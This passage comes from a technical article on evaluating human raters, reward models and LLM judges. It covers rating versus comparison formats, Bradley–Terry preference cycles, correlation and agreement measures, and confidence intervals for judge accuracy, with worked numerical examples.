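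R picks the longer response in 70 of the 100 pairs, so its choices have an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropy is 0.47 bits among pairs where the expert prefers the longer response and 0.97 among the others, for a weighted average of 0.67. The difference, 0.21 bits, is the information R's choices share with the expert's, out of a maximum of one bit for a choice between two responses. The same calculation gives 0.14 bits for H, the crowd rater.

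Small samples inflate this measure, especially for scales with many options. Two unrelated ratings with k options each will appear to share about (k − 1)² / (2n ln 2) bits of information on n items. For 100 items, that is 0.007 bits with two options and 0.12 bits with five. An evaluator who uses this measure to compare rating formats needs to subtract this bias.

The benefit of a finer scale depends on how noisy the rater is. Suppose that quality and the rater's errors are both normally distributed, and that the rater's reliability (the intraclass correlation) is ρ. A rating on an infinitely fine scale carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ) bits of information about quality. By *CyclicJudge*'s estimates, a single LLM judge had a reliability of 0.44, so its ratings carry at most 0.42 bits about quality, although a ten-point scale has a capacity of 3.3 bits. Splitting the ratings at the median into pass and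 fail would still leave 0.24 bits. If the extra options made the judge less consistent and lowered its reliability to 0.28, the fine scale would be no more informative than pass or fail.

Averaging several judges' ratings makes a fine scale more useful. The average of five judges had a reliability of 0.80, so it can carry up to 1.16 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail grade can carry at most 1 bit.

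More options also leave more room for people to use the scale differently, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. But finer scales don't always reduce consistency. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people rated texts more consistently on fine scales than on coarse ones. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average LLM score was 0.853 on a scale of 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The order varied by type of item, and on MT-Bench questions the correlation was highest on 0–10. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tested the effect of the numerical range, not the number of options.

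### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

If a format captures what a rater thinks, ratings of two responses should agree with a direct comparison of them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of responses from an early chatbot. People scored each response from 1 to 7 and, separately, picked the better response or called a tie. The paper then converted the scores into choices to compare them with the direct ones.

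Ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs, and the paper presents the rest as an inconsistency of about 60%. But the two formats favoured opposite responses on only 14.2% of pairs. On the remaining 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties were more common with ratings (40.8%) than with comparisons (30.9%).

Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement when they checked one annotator's comparisons against the verdict of three others, counting half a match when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree on 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1% of pairs. To isolate the effect of format, the same people would have to repeat each format as well as switch between them.

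*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a much closer match between ratings and preferences. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales and then chose between them on the six-step scale in the table above. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But annotators made both judgments in the same task, so they could keep them consistent.

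Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators make finer distinctions when comparing responses than when rating them. That is plausible, but their processing exaggerates the effect. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, and the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair. With five annotators, at least three will always pick the same side, even if they all choose at random.

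### Which format recovers quality better?

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts rank the paintings identically, averaged 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. With only five possible scores for 50 paintings, an expert has to give equal scores in at least 18% of pairs. For each quality, such as composition, each expert made 612 comparisons per category but only 50 ratings. Rankings built from comparisons still showed more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

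Comparisons don't show whether the best painting in a set is good or merely the least bad. The researchers therefore set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used comparisons to order the paintings.

The evidence from legal work is harder to interpret. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers took part and could skip tasks outside their field. On each task they did, they either scored the answers with an expert-written rubric or chose between them. The answer intended to be better won 66.9% of direct comparisons, but only 54.2% of comparisons between rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

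Better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without that part, the comparisons' 66.9% would be about 56%, close to the rubric's figure. The researchers caution that good legal work may need the extra length. Unlike comparisons, rubrics also show which criterion an answer failed.

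How much time comparisons save depends on the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds to rate a caption, and comparisons were only slightly faster.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges were easier to sway with style when they compared responses than when they scored them separately. The researchers rewrote responses that a judge had rejected to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored responses separately. On pairs built to be equally good, judges gave ties in 85–93% of cases when scoring separately and in 2–7% when comparing.

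The ties were correct there, so a high tie rate doesn't always mean the format is inexpressive. But a judge that gives nearly every response the same score would also resist distraction, while missing small improvements. An evaluator needs to test both whether a judge resists distraction and whether it detects small improvements.

Comparisons can also be wasteful when the aim is to find the best few items, because comparing the two worst reveals little about the best. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) therefore combines the formats and allows them to differ in accuracy and cost. A well-chosen comparison can, however, provide information about items it doesn't include. For example, if A has beaten B and C has beaten D, then B beating C suggests that A is better than D.

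### What a single score can't represent

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores, r_A − r_B. The model assumes that each response has one score, whatever it is compared with, and that all raters share those scores, so that any disagreement between them is random. Around a loop of three responses, the scores cancel:

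(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains, no set of scores can fit preferences exactly if their log-odds don't add up to zero around every loop. It connects this to a familiar problem in voting. Suppose three people rank three responses:

- Person 1 prefers A to B to C.
- Person 2 prefers B to C to A.
- Person 3 prefers C to A to B.

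Three people can each rank A, B and C consistently, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority has log-odds of 0.69, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08, whereas Bradley–Terry scores require a sum of zero. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. Any ranking gets at least one majority wrong, so it matches individual choices at most 56% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that can represent the cycle. One person's choices can also form a cycle if, for example, accuracy decides one comparison and tone another.

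Preferences can violate the model without forming a cycle. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. A rate of 73% for A over C would violate the model, even though the preferences still rank A first, B second and C third.

Cycles can easily appear by chance in small samples. If three responses are equally good and a coin decides each comparison, a quarter of the possible outcomes are cycles. With ten independent judgments per pair, the sum of 2.08 has a standard error of about 1.16, so the cycle above could be due to chance. With 100 per pair, the standard error falls to 0.37. If each response appears in only one pair, there are no loops to check.

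A reward can pass the loop test and still be wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers, and the reward model learns that preference.

A split between groups can also pass the test. Suppose half of users score a detailed answer 2, a medium one 0.2 and a brief one −2, and the other half swap the scores for detailed and brief. Across all users, the medium answer beats each of the others 52% of the time, and the detailed and brief answers tie. A score of 0.08 for medium and 0 for the others fits these results exactly. A system trained to maximise this score would give everyone medium answers, although each group would choose its own favourite over the medium answer 86% of the time.

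The compromise may be acceptable, since both groups prefer it to the other group's favourite. But the scores would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone can't identify such a mixture of preferences, and doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. In this example, most people in a split population would rank medium second, whereas indifferent people would rank it last about a third of the time.

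### Richer reward models

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both build on the General Preference Model, which gives each response several numbers instead of one. If response A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂, the log-odds of A over B can be a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, which changes sign when A and B swap. If we treat the two numbers as coordinates and space A, B and C equally around a circle centered on the origin, each beats the next by the same margin, as in the voting example.

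A more flexible model can also fit noise, so an evaluator should check whether it predicts new judgments better than ordinary scores do. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic part to Bradley–Terry scores, which makes this check straightforward. If the cyclic part doesn't improve predictions, a single score per item probably loses little information about those judgments.

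Another extension keeps the single score but predicts the strength of each preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the regression with cutpoints described earlier to the gap between two scores, and estimates from the data how large a gap people call "slightly better". The model's prediction was within one level of the human label on about 85% of held-out pairs. That test is lenient, because always answering "equal" would come within one level on about 55% of pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

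Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on different labels for the same responses, then tested them on the original RewardBench.

| Labels used in training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Which response is better | 91.5 |
| Which is better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating, then which is better and by how much | 93.7 |
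| Written reasons for the preference | 88.1 |

With 2,985 test items, each score has a standard error of at least half a point, so most of these differences are uncertain. The model trained on written reasons did clearly worse, although written reasons have by far the largest capacity. It had to write out a comparison before choosing, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. Written reasons may be more useful in a larger or more structured data set than this one, which had fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

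The format of the final evaluation can also affect which labels look best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. With 553 prompts, the second difference could easily be chance, but the comparison-trained model no longer had a clear lead.

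## Correlation as a measure of rater quality

When raters give scores instead of choices, researchers usually report the correlation between a rater's scores and a reference's. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Correlation doesn't detect some kinds of error, and it depends on the sample of responses as well as on the judge. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that an LLM judge can replace people, although developers often treat it as proof.

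### Three coefficients

The running example consists of choices, so this section uses a small table of scores instead. An expert and an LLM judge score five responses from 1 to 10. The last two columns show the scores of two imaginary raters. The lenient rater adds 2 points to every expert score, and the cautious rater halves the distance of each expert score from the expert's average of 5.

| Response | Expert | Judge | Lenient rater | Cautious rater |
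| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 10 | 6.5 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It uses each score's deviation from that rater's average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The expert's average is 5 and the judge's is 6. The products of their deviations from these averages are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 6, which add up to 11. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the expert and 10 for the judge, so r = 11/√200 = 0.78.

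Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. The expert ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from worst to best, and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, so Σd² is 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge reverses two of the ten pairs (A and B, C and D) and agrees with the expert on the other eight, so τ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. The three coefficients are on different scales, so a τ of 0.60 isn't worse than an r of 0.78.

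Ties can lower a rank coefficient even when the judge never contradicts the expert's order. For example, a judge that passed D and E and failed the rest would have a τ-b (a common version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties) of only 0.77.

Pearson's r also works for choices coded as 0 and 1. In the running example, it is 0.53 between the reward model R and the expert, and 0.43 between the crowd rater H and the expert. Both values are almost the same as the corresponding kappas.

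### What correlation ignores

The lenient and cautious raters both have a perfect correlation with the expert on all three coefficients, although neither reproduces the expert's scores.

| | Judge | Lenient rater | Cautious rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson's r | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference from the expert | +1.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.8 to 3.8 | 2.0 to 2.0 | −2.2 to 2.2 |
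| Responses scoring 6 or more (expert: 2) | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The limits of agreement, from *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986), are the mean difference between two raters plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within these limits. The judge's differences from the expert are 3, 0, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the limits are −1.8 and 3.8. An evaluator can then decide whether errors of that size are acceptable, ideally using a threshold set in advance.

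Bland and Altman's example compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. Across 17 people the correlation was 0.94, but under the limits of agreement the two readings could differ by nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction. The limits were also uncertain because the sample was so small, and the 95% interval for the lower one ran from −114 to −45. Bland and Altman recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings. For the cautious rater, the differences on such a plot would fall steadily from +1.5 to −1.5.

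How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Compression, like leniency, changes how many responses pass a fixed threshold, but not which of several responses a rater ranks first.

Real judges compress their scores too. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied a judge based on Mistral Large that rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the median human rating, but it never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, whereas the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. On relevance, another judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25, because alpha is lower when raters use the scale differently.

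In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.275 with human ratings and a mean absolute error of 27.7 points, and were 23.0 points higher on average. The last two figures imply that overrating accounts for about 25 of the 27.7 points and underrating for the rest. A developer could reduce this leniency by subtracting a constant from the model's ratings, but the correlation would stay at 0.275. Correlation and mean absolute error can also rank judges differently. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), which tested judges on answers to statistics problems, a Mistral model had a slightly lower mean absolute error and a Llama model had a slightly higher correlation.

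A p-value is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports correlations of 0.88 and 0.86 between an LLM judge and people on 100 outputs, and takes p-values far below 0.001 as evidence that the judge is reliable. The p-values only rule out a correlation of zero, and with 100 items even a correlation of 0.20 is significant at the 5% level. The correlations themselves are much better evidence for this judge, as are its average scores, which are within 0.05 points of the human averages.

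### Unreliable ratings lower the correlation

Suppose that each rater's score is a stable part plus random error, so that x = T + e for the human reference and y = U + f for the judge. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing on average to the products of deviations, so x and y have the same covariance as T and U. But the errors do increase the standard deviations that we divide by. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance, so each standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/√reliability, and

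observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the human reference and 0.9 for the judge, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.59. Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, derives the same shrinkage and notes that more observations don't reduce it. With more items, the estimate becomes more precise but converges to 0.59 rather than 0.8.

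Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation. Spearman (1910) defended this correction against "much opposition", arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone measured the two things. When choosing a judge, however, correcting only for the human raters' errors is usually better, because the judge's random errors will remain when a developer uses it. With an observed correlation of 0.59 and a human reliability of 0.6, this gives 0.59/√0.6 = 0.76.

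The correction is imprecise when labels are few, because the reliability it uses is also an estimate. A human reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.6 would give a fully corrected correlation of 0.88, and a reliability of 0.7 would give 0.74. The correction also assumes that the two raters' errors are unrelated. If both overrate long responses, part of the observed correlation comes from the shared bias, and dividing by a number below 1 enlarges that part too.

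The formula also explains why a judge can correlate better with people than people do with each other. If two people share a stable opinion and each has a reliability of 0.6, their ratings correlate at 0.6. A judge that reproduced that opinion without noise would correlate with either person's ratings at √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, found this pattern with DeepSeek v4-Pro as the judge. It attributes the stronger correlation to the wider spread of the judge's scores, which were too high for the best models and too low for the worst. But stretching a judge's scores leaves Pearson's r unchanged, just as compressing them did for the cautious rater. A wider spread raises the correlation only if the noise doesn't grow with it. The judge may therefore be less noisy than one person, but its scores could still be a poor guide to how good the models are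 in absolute terms.

### The range of quality in the sample

A judge's correlation is lower when the responses are close in quality. Suppose that the expert's scores are exact and that the judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the quality of the responses has a standard deviation of s, then

r = s / √(s² + 1.5²)

This gives a correlation of 0.80 when s is 2 points, 0.55 when it is 1 and 0.32 when it is 0.5, although the judge's errors are the same size each time. A judge validated on a mixture of good and bad responses may therefore be little use for comparing two strong models.

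Restricted range may help to explain why language models' ratings correlated less with people's on translations from 2023 than on translations from 2020 in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 data sets with human annotations. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) used the collection to test 11 language models as judges. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell from 0.63 to 0.22 for English to German, and from 0.54 to 0.17 for Chinese to English. Correlations also fell in both language pairs for the other five models in the main results. Translation systems may have become better and more alike by 2023, but other differences between the data sets could also have affected the correlations.

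Researchers can widen the range of scores by choosing items from across the scale. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) drew 50 responses from each fifth of the scoring scale, and four LLM judges' scores on these 250 responses correlated at 0.86 to 0.90. The correlation will probably be lower in ordinary use if most responses there score about the same.

Pooling different groups of items has a similar effect. Suppose that half the responses come from a weak system, which the expert and the judge both score 3 on average, and half from a strong one, which they both score 7 on average. Within each system, each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two raters' scores are uncorrelated. The gap between the systems adds 4 to each rater's variance of 1 and gives the scores a covariance of 4, so the pooled correlation is 4/5 = 0.80. The judge's scores identify the stronger system but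 don't separate good responses from bad ones within either system.

Mixing easy and hard prompts can inflate the correlation in the same way, because every system tends to score well on the easy ones. In Bland and Altman's data, the two meters correlated at 0.88 among people with low readings and 0.90 among those with high readings, but at 0.94 for everyone together. Computing the correlation separately within each prompt or system removes the effect. Pooling can also lower a correlation, for instance if the judge is harsh on the topics where the responses are best.

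### Measured correlations of LLM judges

Across JUDGE-BENCH's data sets with graded scores, GPT-4o had the highest average Spearman correlation with people, at 0.50. Its correlation on individual data sets ranged from 0.17 for the 2023 Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 for reasoning about school mathematics problems. Where annotators chose between categories, its average kappa was 0.28. All the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts, and matched people better on human-written text than on machine-generated text. These models are now old, so the levels are of historical interest, but the wide variation between tasks is a good reason to validate a judge on the task it will be used for.

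Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated an upper bound for some data sets from the correlation between single annotators and the combined human rating. GPT-4o exceeded this bound on recipes (0.78 versus 0.65), which is possible if the model has less random error than one person. The researchers warn that shared biases can also make people and LLM judges appear aligned.

More recent results vary as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported correlations between LLM judges and experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. We can't use them to rank the judges, because the studies differ in their tasks and probably also in how reliable their experts were and how much the quality of the responses varied.

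Elangovan and colleagues showed that an overall coefficient can hide where a judge's errors occur. They grouped items by how much human annotators agreed, then compared Claude 3 Sonnet's majority verdict over repeated runs with the human majority. The items below come from MNLI, a data set in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The last two columns give Krippendorff's alpha.

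| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with human majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge appears to agree with people as well as people agree with each other, but it falls short on the items where people were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create the illusion that the judge approximates the human majority. In their simulation, a rater who answers at random seems to do as well as people when enough items have conflicting labels. This happens because, when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them.

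The comparison between columns is less informative than it looks, because the researchers grouped the items by human agreement. Alpha between people has to be 1.00 on unanimous items, so any judge that makes a mistake there will score lower. It is more useful to know that the judge disagreed with the human label on 11% of unanimous MNLI items and 20% of unanimous items in SNLI, a similar data set. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain these errors, so they are good cases for an evaluator to read. Elangovan and colleagues recommend separating items by human agreement, reporting several kinds of metric, and plotting the ratings.

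*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also points out that aggregate correlation doesn't show whether people and LLM judges find the same items hard to judge. Two judges with the same correlation could therefore fail on quite different responses.

### Correlation across items and across systems

To check whether a judge ranks systems correctly, researchers often average each system's scores before computing the correlation. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) distinguishes this system-level correlation from the summary-level correlation. The system-level correlation uses one pair of averages per system. The summary-level correlation compares the systems' outputs for one input at a time, then averages the resulting correlations over all inputs.

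The system-level correlation can be near 1 even when a judge is poor at scoring individual responses. Suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The expert's and the judge's scores for individual responses vary independently around each system's average, both with a standard deviation of 2 points. Across individual responses, the correlation between their scores is 0.25/(0.25 + 4) = 0.06. Averaging over 100 responses per system divides the variance of 4 by 100, which raises the correlation to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. With 1,000 responses per system, it is 0.98.

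This judge is good enough for ranking systems, but almost useless for choosing the better of two responses. Its ranking of systems would also be wrong if it scored its own family of models too high, because averaging a system's scores doesn't remove that bias.

A system-level correlation can also depend on a single outlier. Suppose the expert gives five systems average scores of 3.0, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3, and the judge gives them 3.0, 7.3, 7.2, 7.1 and 7.0. Pearson's r is 0.99, although the judge has put the top four systems in reverse order. Spearman's coefficient is 0. Organisers of an annual competition for machine translation metrics switched from Spearman's coefficient to Pearson's in 2014, because many systems were nearly tied and Spearman's coefficient penalised metrics harshly for ordering them differently. Recomputing Pearson's r without the weakest system would show whether that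 system accounts for the high correlation. In this example, r falls to −1.

These calculations usually include few systems. The three sets of annotations that Deutsch and colleagues used, among the largest then available for summarisation, covered 16, 25 and 58 systems. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared five models and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between an LLM judge's coherence scores and two human criteria, neither statistically significant. With five systems, Spearman's coefficient is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings match or reverse each other perfectly. Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders, so the chance that unrelated rankings would do this is 2/120, or 0.017. Allowing one swap between neighbours raises the two-sided p-value to 0.083.

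### The uncertainty of a correlation

Because r can't exceed 1, its sampling distribution is lopsided when the true correlation is high. R. A. Fisher's solution was to transform r to a scale without limits, compute the interval there and transform it back:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.6, z is 0.693. With 30 items the standard error is 1/√27 = 0.192, so the interval for z is 0.316 to 1.070, which corresponds to correlations from 0.31 to 0.79. With 100 items the interval for r narrows to 0.46 to 0.71. The five responses in the table above gave r = 0.78, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.98. For Spearman's coefficient, the standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + r²/2), which widens the interval for a coefficient of 0.6 with 100 items to 0.44 to 0.72.

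Fisher's method assumes normally distributed scores and n independent observations. In a system-level correlation, n is the number of systems, so more labels for the same systems don't increase n. Bootstrapping doesn't assume normality, but the evaluator has to decide what to resample. Resampling only the inputs or only the systems treats the other as fixed, so Deutsch and colleagues resampled both to generalise to new systems and new inputs.

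They tested these methods by splitting systems and inputs in half, computing a 95% interval from one half and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other. At the system level, intervals from resampling only the inputs contained that correlation in 58–70% of trials, depending on the data set. Intervals from Fisher's method contained it in 72–87%, and those from resampling both systems and inputs in 82–98%.

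An exact 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second half's value only about 83% of the time, because the second half has sampling error of its own. The 95% that Deutsch and colleagues aimed for is therefore too high. Judged against 83%, Fisher's method did quite well on two of the three data sets, and resampling both gave somewhat too wide intervals on the same two. Resampling only the inputs still gave intervals that were clearly too narrow.

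They also applied the method to ROUGE-2, an older metric that scores a summary by the two-word phrases it shares with a human-written one. With 58 systems, the interval for its system-level τ was 0.49 to 0.74. With 16 systems it was −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could be putting anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the pairs of systems in the wrong order.

### Comparing two judges' correlations

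Two judges' correlations with the same reference aren't independent, because both use the same items and the same human scores. If the sample contains some unusually noisy human ratings, both correlations tend to fall. Overlapping intervals for the two correlations therefore don't show that the judges are equally good.

Williams' test takes this dependence into account. Write r₁ and r₂ for the judges' correlations with the reference and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other. The test statistic is

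t = (r₁ − r₂) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4)

where K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂, and the p-value comes from a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Suppose two judges correlate with the reference at 0.6 and 0.5 on 100 items. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, t is 1.94 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.055. If they correlate with each other at 0.3, t is 1.09 and the p-value is about 0.28. The same gap is stronger evidence of a real difference when the judges correlate more with each other, because more of their sampling error cancels.

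*Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) addressed this problem for machine translation metrics. At the time, researchers generally didn't test whether a new metric's higher correlation was significant. Williams' test later became common in that field, but like Fisher's method, it assumes normally distributed scores.

A paired bootstrap avoids that assumption. It computes both judges' correlations on each resample and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences form an interval, and the evaluator checks whether it includes zero. If several responses share a prompt, they aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample prompts and keep each prompt's responses together.

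A permutation test estimates how large a difference between two judges would arise if they were interchangeable. After putting both judges' scores on the same scale, it swaps their scores on each response with probability one half, and repeats the swapping many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

Deutsch and colleagues compared the power of the three tests by measuring how often each detected the difference between a version of ROUGE and a copy that scored only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected it most often. At the system level, with 16 systems, Williams' test and the paired bootstrap almost never did. Williams' test has more power when correlations are high. In 231 comparisons of translation metrics whose correlations averaged 0.9, it found 81 significant differences, but only 3 when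 the researchers shifted the average down to 0.6.

Many judges have correlations in that lower range. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Qwen 2.5 7B correlated with people at 0.340 (interval 0.178 to 0.491) and Llama 3 8B at 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405). The difference of 0.065 is no larger than the standard error of either correlation, so it is weak evidence that Qwen ranks responses better. Qwen's smaller mean absolute error, 18.6 points against Llama's 27.7, is much stronger evidence that its scores are closer to people's, because the intervals for the two errors are far apart.

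## Confidence intervals, sample sizes and the label budget

The reward model R's accuracy of 78% on the 100 pairs has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 70% to 86%. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few labels the approximation can be poor, and the interval is then usually too narrow.

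### Where the usual interval fails

Suppose a rater is right on all 20 items in a small test. The estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 items can't prove that the rater never errs. With 19 right out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bootstrapping doesn't help in the first case, because every resample also contains 20 correct answers.

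Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the usual interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Both the usual interval and the bootstrap interval contained it less often with fewer items.

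The 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies. For a rater whose true accuracy is 78%, the usual interval from 100 items contains the true value about 93% of the time, but for a rater whose true accuracy is 98%, only about 87% of the time. The second rater makes no errors in 13% of samples (0.98¹⁰⁰), and each of those samples produces an interval of zero width. The method is therefore least reliable for raters whose accuracy is close to 100% or 0%.

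Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual interval and considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages. Miller's disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is mostly about sample size. Miller assumes many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual interval for benchmarks with thousands.

### Two better intervals

The usual method computes the standard error from the observed accuracy. Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 instead considers each possible true accuracy p, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed accuracy p̂ is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits, with z = 1.96, gives

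(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For R, the numerator is 0.799 ± 0.083 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval is 69% to 85%. For the crowd rater H, who matched the expert on 72 pairs, the interval is 63% to 80%. Wilson's interval can't extend below 0% or above 100%. For 19 right out of 20, for example, it is 76% to 99%.

The other method is Bayesian. It starts with every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, then updates on the data. After s correct and f incorrect judgments, the result is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. R's distribution is Beta(79, 23). For both raters, the limits of the interval are almost identical to Wilson's. The Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy if the starting assumption is reasonable.

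In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, both methods came close to 95% coverage even with few items. This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian method than it seems, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the usual interval.

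A perfect score on a small sample doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. If a rater's true error rate is e, the probability of no errors in 50 independent items is (1 − e)⁵⁰. This probability falls to 5% when e is 5.8%, so a rater who makes no errors in 50 items could still have an error rate near 6%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items, so an evaluator would need about 300 items without an error to show that a rater's error rate is below 1%.

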